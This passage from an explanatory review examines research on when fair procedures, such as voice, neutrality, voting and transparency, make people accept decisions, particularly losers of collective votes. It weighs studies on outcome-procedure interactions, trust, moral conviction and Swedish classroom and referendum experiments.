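The second experiment put students in the situation itself. A bogus test told them that they had a "holistic" way of thinking. They then did a counting task, and a fictitious supervisor with a "detail-focused" style decided whether they or another worker would get a bonus. Earlier participants had supposedly rated the supervisor as either fair to everyone or biased against holistic thinkers. Before deciding, the supervisor sent a message either asking for the student's opinion or announcing that it was of no interest. The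 average answers, on seven-point scales, were:

| | Voice | No voice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the manager's choice, unbiased reputation | 6.61 | 5.94 |
| Acceptance of the manager's choice, biased reputation | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Intention to protest about the bonus, unbiased reputation | 2.95 | 4.36 |
| Intention to protest about the bonus, biased reputation | 3.63 | 3.83 |

A chance to speak made students more accepting, or less inclined to protest, only if they thought the authority was unbiased. When they thought it was biased, neither difference was statistically significant. Losing the bonus also seemed to provoke more protest when the supervisor had a reputation for bias (4.09 among losers, 3.36 among winners), but this evidence is weak because the relevant interaction was only marginally significant.

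These results are hard to fit into the simplest form of either theory. If treatment matters only as a sign of standing in one's own group, students should not have minded when an outsider refused to hear them, yet the unbiased supervisor's refusal raised their intention to protest by 1.4 points. If treatment matters only as a clue to whether an authority is trustworthy, it should have mattered less once students knew that the supervisor was fair. Ståhl and colleagues suggest that people value a say when they believe the authority will consider it, so an invitation to speak from a biased authority offers them neither influence nor respect.

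In the tax compliance study, by contrast, fair procedures had a stronger effect on citizens who had little trust in the authorities. The two findings may be compatible. A taxpayer with low trust might only have doubts, which fair treatment can ease, whereas Ståhl and colleagues gave students fairly definite evidence of bias.

Neither experiment included an authority from the students' own group, so they can't show how much it mattered that the manager or supervisor was an outsider. *How do people react to negative procedures?* varied group membership directly. When an experimenter refused participants a say but gave one to somebody else, participants reacted worst if both the experimenter and the other person came from another group. Unequal treatment apparently looks more like discrimination when the person who benefits belongs to the authority's group.

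### Who can show respect in a vote?

In all these studies, people could judge someone's conduct, or at least imagine it. A vote count can be correct or incorrect, but voters can see neutrality and respect only in the conduct of the people involved in it.

The most obvious candidate is the organizer. A teacher can explain the options evenhandedly, count the ballots in front of the class and take a complaint seriously. She resembles the authorities in the research, except that she doesn't choose the result. Trust mattered more in disputes with a third party, perhaps because of the third party's power. If so, students would probably worry less about the motives of a teacher who only counts ballots than about those of a teacher who can reject them.

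Whoever sets the agenda may influence the result more than the organizer does. If the principal strikes the trip off the list before the vote, the students who wanted it lose because of somebody's preference, even if the teacher counts the votes fairly. Voters often don't see this stage. When they don't, a principal who drew up the list fairly gets no credit for it, and students who already suspect her of bias see no evidence that they're wrong.

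Fellow voters matter because they make the decision. *Group voice and acceptance of decisions* explains that, from a relational perspective, voice shows people whether the decision-maker values and respects them. In a class vote, the decision-makers are the other students. The dispute studies suggest that equals can convey respect too. In the first study, 637 of the 711 students whom Lind and colleagues could classify had relied mainly on persuasion or negotiation, without a third party, and respect still predicted how fair they thought the process was. Classmates can show respect by listening to the other side's arguments and not gloating when they win. In a national vote, most voters never meet, so they have to judge one another's respect from the campaign or the news.

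This is a particular problem for a minority that repeatedly loses votes to the same majority. Its members may come to see the majority much as the Swedish students saw the biased manager, and to identify mainly with one another. If the findings of Huo, Ståhl and their colleagues also apply to voting, a courteous organizer and an honest count will do little to make them accept another defeat.

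## When does a fair procedure soften a bad outcome, and when does it fail to?

Psychologists have long claimed that a fair procedure matters most to losers. They may look for a reason to accept or reject the decision, while people who got what they wanted have little reason to ask how it was made. But a minority that loses every vote may still find the next defeat hard to accept.

This is a claim about an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. A short equation expresses it:

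acceptance = *a* + *b*P + *c*O + *d*PO

P is 1 if the procedure is fair and 0 if it is unfair. O is 1 if the person gets the outcome she wanted and 0 if she doesn't. The claim is that *d* is negative. To see what that means, take some made-up numbers on a seven-point scale: *a* = 2, *b* = 2, *c* = 3 and *d* = −1.5. A student's acceptance of her class's decision is then:

| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from a fair procedure |
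|---|---|---|---|
| She loses | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She wins | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from winning | 3 | 1.5 | |

The fair procedure raises her acceptance by 2 points if she loses but by only half a point if she wins. It also halves the gap in her acceptance between winning and losing, from 3 points to 1.5.

Losers gain *b* from a fair procedure, and *d* is how much more or less winners gain than losers. If *d* were zero, the student would still gain 2 points when she lost, and the same when she won. If *b* were zero, *d* could still be negative, because a fair procedure might do nothing for losers and annoy winners. A study that finds no interaction therefore doesn't show that fair procedures fail to help losers. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, for example, having a voice benefited winners and losers about equally.

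### The evidence for the interaction

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed results from 45 independent samples. In the most common pattern, shown in the table, the procedure mattered more when the outcome was bad, and the outcome mattered more when the procedure was unfair.

In a 1993 experiment by Jerald Greenberg, 102 undergraduates did a clerical task for pay and could then take more money than he owed them. They stole the most when he had both underpaid them and used an unfair procedure. Another study followed employees through a year-long pay freeze. Half of them attended workshops that gave them reasons to think management had handled the freeze fairly. Financial hardship from the freeze was strongly related to employees' trust in the company and commitment to it, but only among those who had not attended.

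The review shows that the pattern appears in many settings, but not how often it appears or how large it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table includes only studies with a significant interaction on at least one main measure. A footnote lists five studies that found no interaction and three that found the opposite one. Some studies in the table support the pattern only in part. One study of workers disciplined by a supervisor tested 18 possible interactions and found 5. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to job satisfaction.

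They did examine whether the rating scales could have produced the pattern. On one measure in a mock trial, winners gave even an unfair procedure 8.83 out of 9. A fair procedure can't raise a rating that high by much, so *d* will come out negative whatever people feel. But on other measures in the same experiment, winners' ratings were as low as 5.25, and the interaction still appeared. Ratings near the top of the scale were rare in the other studies too.

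Most of the field studies concerned workplaces or legal cases, and often the treatment of one person. A few dealt with a single decision for a whole workforce, such as a smoking ban, but management made that decision without a vote. Perhaps the closest to a group decision was an experiment with 20 teams of managers, in which a leader chose a strategy after hearing the members' views. Members whom the leader overruled were more committed to the decision if the leader had visibly paid attention to their views, and this mattered less to members who got their way. Experiments with Swedish school classes, where the class itself could decide, did not find that the effect of a fair procedure depended on whether students got their way.

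### Why would losers care more?

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations:

- *Resentment.* According to Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a decision when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see no justification for the one they got. A fair procedure supplies the justification.
- *Self-interest.* As in the self-interest model, the hope of better results later makes today's loss seem less important.
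- *Standing in the group.* People whom a group treats unfairly start to see the relationship as a business deal and judge it by what they get.
- *Blame.* People who lose look for a cause. In a mock trial by Lind and Robin Lissak (1985), some participants learned that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. Those who lost could blame the friendship. Those who won had beaten the odds and were especially satisfied.

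None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Many studies found the interaction in one-off laboratory sessions, where self-interest can't explain much. Resentment explains anger at whoever made the decision, but it is less clear why resentment should make people rate the outcome itself as less fair, as they did in several studies.

The explanations share the assumption that people try harder to make sense of bad or unexpected events. Brockner and Wiesenfeld infer that the interaction between procedure and outcome should be weaker among people who expect to lose, and in organizations where everyone is used to unfairness. If they are right, a fair procedure would do less to soften defeat for a permanent minority, whose members expect to lose, but the inference still needs testing.

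It also matters whether people learn about the procedure or the result first. In four Dutch experiments, students found out whether they had got a job or passed a test, and whether the selection or grading had been accurate. When they learned about the procedure first, it had a large effect on those who failed and a small one on those who succeeded. When they learned the result first, the procedure had a smaller effect on those who failed and none on those who succeeded. Voters usually know something about the rules before they know the result, which should give the procedure more weight. But if a dispute over the count breaks out only after the result is known, defeat will probably influence how the losers judge the count.

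### Losers who blame themselves

A fair procedure can also keep losers from blaming the procedure for their loss. Someone who fails an exam can tell herself the grading was arbitrary, unless she knows it was fair.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld report four samples in which the interaction reversed when researchers asked people about themselves instead of about the decision. In one experiment, undergraduates took a test that supposedly measured their potential as managers. The experimenters gave them good or bad results and described the evaluation as fair or unfair. Ratings of fairness followed the usual pattern. But the gap in self-esteem between students given good results and those given bad results was wider when the evaluation was described as fair, so *d* in the equation was positive.

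A wider gap could mean that successful students felt better, that unsuccessful ones felt worse, or both. *What fair procedures say about me* (2007) has more direct evidence about people who get a bad outcome. The more they based their identity on achievement, the more negatively they reacted to a bad outcome from a fair procedure. The two patterns can also occur together, as *High procedural fairness* (2002) found in one of its studies. A rejected applicant may think better of the company but worse of herself because it assessed her properly.

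How much a fair vote softens a loss probably depends on what people are voting on. A student who wanted a class trip can lose a fair vote without concluding anything about her abilities. If she loses a fair election for class president, she learns that most of her classmates preferred someone else.

### Trust changes the pattern

In experiments by Ståhl and colleagues, Swedish students cared about having a say only if they thought the authority was unbiased. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, examined how trust affects the interaction between procedure and outcome. They ran four workplace surveys in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, followed by an experiment with 247 adults.

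Participants in the experiment imagined applying for a desirable job. They read that the human resources manager was either trustworthy or untrustworthy, that they did or didn't get an offer, and that the decision took account of either all nine parts of the selection process or only one. They then rated how attractive they found the organization on a seven-point scale:

| Manager's reputation | Result | One part used | All nine parts used | Gain from the fairer procedure |
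|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | No offer | 2.90 | 4.94 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthy | Offer | 5.25 | 6.00 | 0.75 |
| Untrustworthy | No offer | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.18 |
| Untrustworthy | Offer | 4.02 | 5.03 | 1.01 |

The fairer procedure helped rejected applicants most when the manager was trustworthy (*d* = 0.75 − 2.04 = −1.29), but did almost nothing for them when the manager was untrustworthy (*d* = +0.83). The positive value was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two values was. The surveys showed a similar difference.

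Bianchi and colleagues argue that people stick to what they expect of an authority until both the result and the procedure contradict it. Either a good result or a fair procedure is enough to keep the goodwill of employees who trust a manager, but employees who distrust the manager need both before they change their minds. In the two surveys that recorded job tenure, the pattern was stronger among newer employees. They are probably still comparing the job with what they expected, so this finding fits the argument, though it doesn't prove it.

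Across all participants, the simple interaction from the 1996 review did not appear in any of the five studies. Bianchi and colleagues speculate that people have become less trusting of authorities since the earlier research. Alternatively, the review may have made the pattern look more regular than it is because it was built around significant results.

The experiment measured how people felt about an imaginary employer, not whether they accepted a decision. But if acceptance works the same way, fair procedures do least to increase acceptance among losers who distrust the people in charge, and these are often the people whose acceptance is most in doubt.

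### When the outcome is a moral question

Like distrust, moral conviction can weaken the effect of a fair procedure. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that the procedure matters very little when people judge a decision by their moral convictions, which she calls moral mandates. A moral mandate is an attitude that a person holds strongly and with certainty, considers important, and sees as a matter of right and wrong. In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) argues that people have a strong motive to defend their moral mandates because these express values central to their identity.

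The theory predicts that if people have a moral mandate, a fair procedure won't make an outcome they consider wrong seem fair. It also predicts that such an outcome will make them look for flaws in the procedure, so even a proper one will come to seem unfair.

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested both with newspaper-style accounts of a murder case. They first confirmed that students saw trial verdicts in moral terms. The students strongly agreed that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, but they were lukewarm about letting some guilty people go free because nobody could prove their guilt.

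Another 136 students each read one of 12 versions of the case. In some versions the defendant had bragged to friends about the murders, in others somebody else had bragged about them, and in the rest the defendant's guilt was unclear. To get a search warrant, the detective either told the magistrate the truth or lied. The jury then convicted or acquitted the defendant.

Students judged the fairness of the outcome mainly by whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt, which explained 41 percent of the variation in their ratings. The detective's conduct explained 3 percent and made a noticeable difference only when guilt was unclear. In that case, on a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the outcome 1.04 after a proper investigation and −0.41 after an improper one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Students also considered the trial itself less fair if it reached the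 wrong verdict, even when the detective had behaved properly.

Perhaps lying to a magistrate wasn't a serious enough violation. In a second experiment, with 123 students, the defendant was either sentenced to death after a fair trial or shot dead on the courthouse steps by a victim's father. When his guilt was unclear, students rated his death as fairer after a trial (0.35) than after the shooting (−1.29). When students knew whether he was guilty, Skitka and Houston detected no difference, but with only about 20 students per version, they could easily have missed a modest one.

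A more basic weakness of the design is that students who knew who had committed the murders had both a moral conviction about the verdict and information that the jury lacked. A trial is supposed to find out whether someone is guilty, so students who already knew the answer had less need of one. Fairness heuristic theory, according to which people use procedures to fill gaps in their knowledge, predicts much the same results without reference to morality. To isolate the effect of conviction, researchers need to compare people who know the same facts but differ in how strongly they feel.

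### Does conviction override procedure?

A real dispute, over custody of Elián González, provided such a comparison. In 1999, rescuers found the five-year-old floating off Florida after his mother drowned on the way from Cuba. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and his father wanted him back. Federal officers eventually seized the boy in a raid before dawn, and he returned to Cuba with his father some weeks later.

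Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed a random sample of Americans before the raid, just after it, and on the day Elián left. The strength of people's moral convictions about the case best predicted whether they accepted the decision and thought it fair, and how fair they later found the procedure. Their pre-raid judgments of how fairly the government had acted did not significantly improve the predictions.

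Napier and Tyler (2008) reanalyzed these data, along with Skitka's 2002 data on abortion, immigration and gay rights, in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* They concluded that procedure consistently influenced people's reactions, even when a decision threatened their moral convictions. In the Elián survey, people who had thought the government fair before the raid reacted more favorably afterwards on every measure, and moral conviction did not detectably weaken this relationship.

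Napier and Tyler's case is weaker for the 2002 data, in which earlier views of the procedure predicted later views of the procedure but not whether people thought the outcome fair. They acknowledge this and attribute it to their measure of outcome fairness, which they could not distinguish statistically from moral outrage. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier views of the procedure were unrelated to this measure even among people with no strong conviction, who should have shown the ordinary fair process effect. But it also means that these data can't show that procedure affects judgments of the outcome.

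Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, conceded that earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict later views of it, even among people with strong convictions, but maintained that these views have little or no effect on whether people accept the decision or think the outcome fair. They also objected that Napier and Tyler had used fairness ratings to predict acceptance without establishing that the perceptions of fairness came first. Someone furious about the raid might refuse to accept it and, for the same reason, call the procedure unfair.

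That objection is sound, but Skitka and Mullen's preferred solution also has a problem. Before the raid, people could judge only how the government had behaved until then. Seizing a child by force was a new part of the procedure, and it probably changed some people's minds about the government's fairness. If earlier ratings predict acceptance poorly, that may be because they were out of date.

Experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers decide who gets the fair procedure. Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues (2009), in *When do fair procedures not matter?*, ran two studies, with 108 and 277 participants, on outcomes that violate a central part of someone's personal or social identity. Having a voice did not make the procedure or the outcome seem fairer to people facing such an outcome. Mayer and colleagues traced this to participants' doubts about whether anyone had considered their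 opinions before deciding. This matches Skitka's prediction that people will look for a flaw. Voice is easy to fault because nobody can see how seriously a decision-maker took an argument.

Anger may also contribute. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, give emotion an important role in these reactions. They also report that people's view of an authority's legitimacy is affected by whether it reaches the outcome they consider morally right. A decision that offends people's convictions can therefore make the authority seem less legitimate, as well as making the decision harder to accept.

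Overall, the data support Skitka and Mullen's later claim that moral convictions *often* override procedure, at least for acceptance and the perceived fairness of the outcome. They don't support Skitka's stronger earlier claim that for people with a moral mandate "any means justifies the mandated end". The studies by Mayer and colleagues strengthen the case because they varied voice directly, but they measured perceived fairness, not acceptance. Much of the evidence is again about individuals, such as a murder defendant or one boy and his family. The surveys on abortion, immigration and gay rights come closer to collective decisions, but the respondents had no vote on the matter.

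A fair procedure can presumably sway a person on one question but not on another. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, suggest that people think about fairness like economists when money is at stake, like politicians when their standing is, and like theologians when a question touches on what gives their lives meaning. A student who wanted a trip may accept a fair class vote to give the money to charity instead. But if the charity tests drugs on animals and she believes this is wrong, an honest count may do little to change her mind, and she may start to wonder whether the teacher cut the discussion short.

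## Does the effect hold when the decision binds a whole group?

Most research on fair procedures concerns decisions about one person, such as a job applicant or a defendant. When a class votes on its money, one result applies to everyone. In three studies of group decisions, reported in *Realpolitik versus fair process*, Leung, Tong and Lind (2007) found that people's endorsement of a decision depended more on how favorable the outcome was for the group than on how fair they thought the procedure was. This differs from the pattern researchers usually see with individuals.

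When people evaluated the authority responsible for the decision, procedural fairness mattered more than the outcome, as is usual. Two researchers could therefore study the same class vote and reach different conclusions about whether fair procedures work if one asked about the teacher and the other asked about the decision.

### Loyal members and bad results

In a survey by Huo and colleagues, employees who identified more with their organization gave more weight to how a supervisor treated them. Ståhl and colleagues describe this as the typical result of such surveys. For group decisions, by contrast, Leung and colleagues found that procedural justice had less influence on endorsement of the decision, and the collective outcome had more, among people who identified more with the group.

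These results may be compatible, because the loss falls on different parties. An employee who loses a conflict with her supervisor bears the loss herself, and if she feels part of the organization, she may worry less about it than about her standing. When a government makes a bad deal for the whole country, the loss falls on the group that a loyal citizen cares about, so loyalty gives her a reason to mind it. She also learns little about her own standing from the way the government made the deal, since it treated millions of other people the same way.

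If this explanation is right, an organizer can't count on group loyalty to make people accept losing a fair vote. The student most devoted to her class might be the most upset when it makes a choice she thinks is bad. But members of a voting group often disagree about what is good for the group, and a devoted student may respect her classmates' judgment more than an indifferent one would. It is therefore hard to predict how loyalty affects the losers of a vote.

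### Four paths to acceptance

Leung and colleagues studied how fair people thought a procedure was, but an organizer can directly change only the procedure itself. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009, they found just 52 that reported experiments in which researchers changed the procedure. Three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. None systematically compared the procedure's effect on perceived fairness with the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance.

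Their own model has four paths:

- A runs from the actual procedure to perceived fairness.
- B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance of the decision.
- C runs from the outcome to perceived fairness. People who lose call the same procedure less fair.
- D runs from the outcome straight to acceptance. People who lose are less willing to go along, however fair they think the procedure was.

Research on procedural justice has concentrated on A and B. Skitka's claim about moral convictions describes an extreme case in which D is so strong that B hardly matters.

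The first of the Swedish experiments shows how the paths combine. The researchers asked travelers at Gothenburg's central station to imagine that their municipality was considering a ban on religious symbols in schools. The travelers said whether they wanted the ban. They then read that expert administrators, local politicians or citizens could make the decision, and afterward learned who had made it and whether the ban had passed. The comparison between a referendum and a decision by experts covers 312 people.

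Each person rated how fair things had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" the decision, on seven-point scales. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 equals 0.6 points on the original scale.

A referendum instead of an expert decision raised perceived fairness by 0.285 (path A). Going from the lowest to the highest fairness rating went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance (path B). The effect of the procedure through perceived fairness is the product of the two:

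0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

Procedural justice theory assumes that a procedure affects acceptance only through people's judgment of it. Esaiasson and colleagues checked this by also estimating a direct effect, which was close to zero (−0.011). Adding this to the effect through people's judgment (0.108) gives a total effect of 0.097.

For the outcome, the effect through paths C and B is 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074. Adding 0.323 from path D brings the total effect to 0.397. On the original scale, holding a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4.

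In this experiment, people rated the referendum 1.7 points fairer, but acceptance rose only about a third as much. Looking at the first two paths separately would make this seem like a success for the theory. Some people also called the process fair because they had won, so in an ordinary survey, some of the effect of winning would look like an effect of the procedure.

### Twenty-seven comparisons

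Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 such experiments. Eighteen used vignettes (short descriptions of an imagined decision), and nine took place in high school classes that had to decide about real money. The money, an average of about $290 per class, would go either to Doctors Without Borders or to a joint celebration. High school classes in Sweden stay together for most subjects throughout their education, so the students would still be together after the decision.

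Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other twelve compared two versions of the same arrangement. In some, for instance, students voted either secretly or openly, or read about either a calm or a spiteful public debate. In others, either voters elected the representatives or the researchers picked them by lot.

The results were consistent:

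| Effect | Statistically significant in |
|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness (A) | 19 of 27 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance (B) | 27 of 27 |
| Outcome on perceived fairness (C) | 25 of 27 |
| Outcome on acceptance, directly (D) | 26 of 27 |
| Procedure on acceptance, in total | 7 of 27 |
| Outcome on acceptance, in total | 27 of 27 |

Across Esaiasson and colleagues' estimates, the median effect is 0.344 for the outcome and 0.039 for the procedure, a ratio of almost nine to one. Yet they write that the total effect of the outcome is consistently "about twice as strong" as that of the procedure. The ratio was close to two in only three of the 27 comparisons, and in eight the estimated effect of the procedure was slightly negative.

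Six of the seven significant effects came from comparing a direct vote with another way of deciding. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference. Esaiasson and colleagues think a direct vote is probably the most effective way for a government to win acceptance, but most governments can seldom use one.

The 27 comparisons come from only 12 rounds of data collection, however, and some share participants. For example, the researchers recruited 451 travelers in all and used them to compare a referendum both with experts and with elected representatives. The two comparisons include 312 and 299 people, so at least 160 people count in both. If the travelers who read about a referendum were unusual by chance, that would affect both results.

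The outcome also mattered much more to people who only imagined a decision. The simple average of the outcome effects is 0.39 for the vignettes and 0.21 for the classes with real money. The choice of issue doesn't explain the difference. In two of the vignette experiments, students imagined the same choice between charity and a celebration that the classes with real money faced, and these experiments produced the largest outcome effects, 0.508 and 0.526. In the classes with real money, the effect ranged from 0.113 to 0.364.

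Those two vignette comparisons were small, with 57 and 65 students. Still, vignettes may exaggerate how hard it is to get losers to accept a decision. Losing a real decision may bother people less than they expect. The students in the field experiments also faced classmates who had wanted the opposite, and most had heard their reasons, which may have made the loss easier to accept. This doesn't make the procedure more important, since its average effect was tiny in both the vignettes (0.05) and the classes (0.02).

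### A discussion, a vote and a biased organizer

Much of the Swedish research compares forms of government, which procedural justice theory was not originally about. Three of the classroom experiments come closer to the theory's main ideas. Two varied whether students could discuss the question before the decision, and the third varied whether the organizers were biased.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on perceived fairness | Total effect on acceptance | Effect of a favorable outcome on acceptance |
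|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion before the teacher decided | 0.166 | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Discussion before a class vote | −0.038 (not significant) | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.364 |
| Unbiased instead of biased organizers | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |

The two discussion experiments appear to use the 12 classes that Persson and colleagues had described earlier, since the numbers of students match. Persson and colleagues call their measure perceived legitimacy, but it is the same question about how fair things had been. The average answers on the seven-point scale were:

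| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher decided | 3.64 | 4.80 |
| Class voted | 6.02 | 5.93 |

When the teacher decided, a discussion raised perceived fairness by more than a point, even though the students knew the teacher could ignore everything they said. Persson and colleagues traced the improvement to students' sense of having influenced the decision, not to a better opinion of the decision itself. That sense of influence could partly reflect having been heard.

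Yet the students who had a discussion were only about 0.1 points more willing to accept the decision on the seven-point scale. This is the most direct test of whether voice makes people accept a collective decision, but it is imprecise. It compared three classes with three others, and students in the same class share a teacher, a discussion and a result, so one unpopular teacher could affect a third of the students in a condition. The true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.6 points, though that would still be smaller than the estimated effect of getting the preferred outcome.

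The classes also had less to complain about than the design suggests, because five of the six teachers chose what most of their students wanted. Discussion may be more useful when an authority overrules the majority, but the experiment could barely test this.

A discussion before a vote didn't even make the procedure seem fairer. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that voting already gave students enough of a part in the decision. Fairness ratings also had little room to rise, because students who voted without a discussion already rated the procedure about 6 out of 7. A discussion might help more when people distrust the vote. It might also help people choose well, whether or not it makes the vote seem fairer.

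The experiment with biased organizers had a different result. In some classes, the experimenters respected the vote. In others, they favored the option that had lost and forced the class to vote again. Students' willingness to accept the decision was 0.8 points higher when the experimenters had not interfered, and 1.5 points higher when students got the outcome they wanted. The 0.8-point difference was the second-largest effect of any procedure in the 27 comparisons, and the largest in a real class.

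Only 0.050 of the total effect of 0.135 was mediated by perceived fairness. The other 0.085 was direct, contrary to the theory's assumption that procedures work through people's judgments of them. Perhaps students thought the first vote had settled the matter, so the second result wasn't the class's decision. If so, they objected to who had made the decision as well as to how fair the process was. Some students may also have resisted because they were annoyed at being forced to vote again.

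Vote organizers can tentatively conclude from the three experiments that adding a discussion to a vote that already seems fair probably does little for acceptance, but interfering with the result can noticeably harm it.

### Students, short questions and other weaknesses

Most of the participants were Swedish high school students aged 16 to 19, who have little experience of political decisions. The researchers also studied travelers, teachers and political science students, and found similar results. To address the reliance on high school students more fully, they ran a 28th experiment with 1,001 adults from a panel that a survey company had recruited at random from the Swedish population.

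These adults considered whether their municipality should ban begging, a heated political issue in Sweden at the time. Some read that citizens had decided in a referendum, and others that the elected council had decided. They again saw the referendum as fairer, by 0.123. But its total effect on acceptance was 0.024 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.416 for a favorable outcome. Because the sample was large, the margin of error is small enough that the effect of a referendum is unlikely to exceed about 0.06, or a seventh of the effect of the outcome.

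This largely answers the concern about young participants, but only for the choice between a referendum and a council. The researchers tested discussions and biased organizers only on students.

Another objection is that a single question can hardly capture something as complicated as perceived fairness. In some experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues asked several versions of the question, including how fairly people felt they had been treated, and the answers were closely related (most correlations were between .70 and .84). In the begging experiment, they also used a second pair of questions, about how just the process was and whether people would follow or oppose the decision. With these questions, the effect of the referendum fell to 0.004, while the effect of the outcome remained large at 0.377.

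These are still questionnaire answers, and it costs nothing to tell a survey company that one would oppose a begging ban.

Esaiasson and colleagues assigned procedures at random, so they can tell how the procedures affected acceptance. They did not assign perceived fairness, so path B, from perceived fairness to acceptance, is open to the objection that Skitka and Mullen raised against Napier and Tyler. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that they probably oversimplified by assuming that influence runs only from fairness to acceptance. This casts doubt on their explanation of how procedures work, but not on the finding that changing them had little effect.

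The evidence for the effect of the outcome is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the procedure. In many vignettes, the researchers decided at random whether a ban passed, so chance helped determine who won. But in six of the later experiments everybody read about the same decision, and in the field experiments the class, its representatives or its teacher made most of the decisions. Winners and losers in these experiments differed in what they wanted, and may have differed in other ways too. For example, students who wanted to give the money to charity might be more willing to accept any decision. This is less of a worry for the vignettes, because the researchers had compared people who lost for opposite reasons in their earlier experiments and found no difference in their reactions.

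All the experiments took place in Sweden. Esaiasson and colleagues also point to survey experiments that Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist (2008) ran in Switzerland and the United States. In those experiments, the procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. But Earle and Siegrist asked about support for the decision-makers' efforts in general, not about acceptance of a particular decision.

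### Decent procedures compared with decent procedures

The biggest limitation is the choice of procedures. A referendum, a vote in an elected council and a decision by expert administrators are all normal ways for a democracy to decide, and people may prefer one but still find the others acceptable. The outcomes, however, ranged from exactly what a person wanted to the opposite. Because the experiment changed the outcome much more than the procedure, the outcome naturally had the larger effect, so the nine-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much procedures matter in general.

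Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to what they call a decent democratic authority, which they think has little to gain from improving its procedures further. The evidence supports this claim well, but the experiment with biased organizers suggests that a government would lose acceptance if it rigged a vote.

Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, used a similar design with a sharper contrast between good and bad procedures. Before the 2017 local elections in Portugal, they surveyed 939 people online about a mayor who had to choose between restoring historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. Everyone learned that the mayor had chosen accessibility, but the procedure varied:

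- Voice. The mayor either let citizens speak at a public meeting or made the decision immediately in a closed one.
- Neutrality. The mayor consulted either independent experts or only local leaders from the mayor's own party.
- Transparency. The mayor published the documents before the decision, or released them only afterwards to people who asked.

The procedure now mattered more than the outcome. The table gives standardized effects, which can be compared with one another but not with the Swedish figures.

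| | Effect of the fairer procedure on satisfaction with the council | Effect of the preferred outcome on satisfaction | Effect of the fairer procedure on intention to vote for the mayor | Effect of the preferred outcome on intention to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | .42 | .20 | .44 | .31 |
| Neutrality | .37 | .19 | .31 | .20 |
| Transparency | .48 | .20 | .57 | .21 |

Magalhães and Abril may have found an effect because they included bad procedures, but they also changed the question, from acceptance of the decision to support for the people who made it. Leung and colleagues found that procedures matter more for support than for acceptance, so this change alone could account for the result. The choice was also not very divisive, since someone who would rather restore old buildings is unlikely to strongly oppose a wheelchair ramp. The researchers found their respondents through social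 networks and email, so the sample may not represent Portuguese voters.

An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing good and bad procedures on a divisive issue and asking each person about both the decision and the authority. If bad procedures reduce acceptance of the decision about as much as support for the authority, the Swedish results mainly reflect the choice of procedures. If they reduce support much more, Leung and colleagues' distinction is more important.

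### One decision or years of trust

Even if a fair procedure does little to make people accept the decision at hand, it could build trust that makes them more willing to accept later ones. Esaiasson and colleagues leave this possibility open. Their experiments ended after a single decision, so they can't test it.

Grimes (2005), in *Democracy's Infrastructure*, followed a real conflict over several years. The Swedish National Rail Administration was rebuilding the line between Malmö and Gothenburg with a second track and a straighter route. All thirteen municipal governments along the line supported the project, but many residents saw the new railway as a barrier, a nuisance and a danger. Some filed appeals or refused to give up their land. The government had planned to finish the line by the opening of the Öresund Bridge in July 2000, but less than two-thirds of it was complete by then.

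The railway was a hard test for any procedure because its benefits were spread over a whole region, while people who lived beside the tracks bore most of the burden. A community can divide money or compromise on a tax rate, but it can't give everyone an equal share of a railway. Accepting or rejecting the decision also had practical consequences, unlike answering a questionnaire about a school celebration, because appeals could delay construction.

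Grimes surveyed residents of seven communities by mail in 2000 and again in 2002. She distinguished two ideas of a fair process: whether residents were satisfied with their own influence, and whether the Rail Administration responded to public concerns and justified its choices.

Surveying people twice helps to establish which opinion came first. In its simplest form, her approach looks like this:

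trust in 2002 = *a* + *b* × trust in 2000 + *c* × perceived fairness in 2000

If *c* is positive, then among people who trusted the Rail Administration equally in 2000, those who thought the process fairer trusted it more two years later. Earlier trust can't easily explain this difference. A second equation tests whether earlier trust also predicts later views of the process.

Grimes concluded that perceived fairness increased both trust in the Rail Administration and acceptance of its decisions, though not equally. This held regardless of whether the railway affected people directly or whether they had taken an active part in the dispute. The Administration's willingness to justify its decisions mattered more than residents' satisfaction with their own influence. *Organizing consent* (Grimes, 2006) again reported that residents' views of the process affected both their trust and their willingness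 to accept the outcome.

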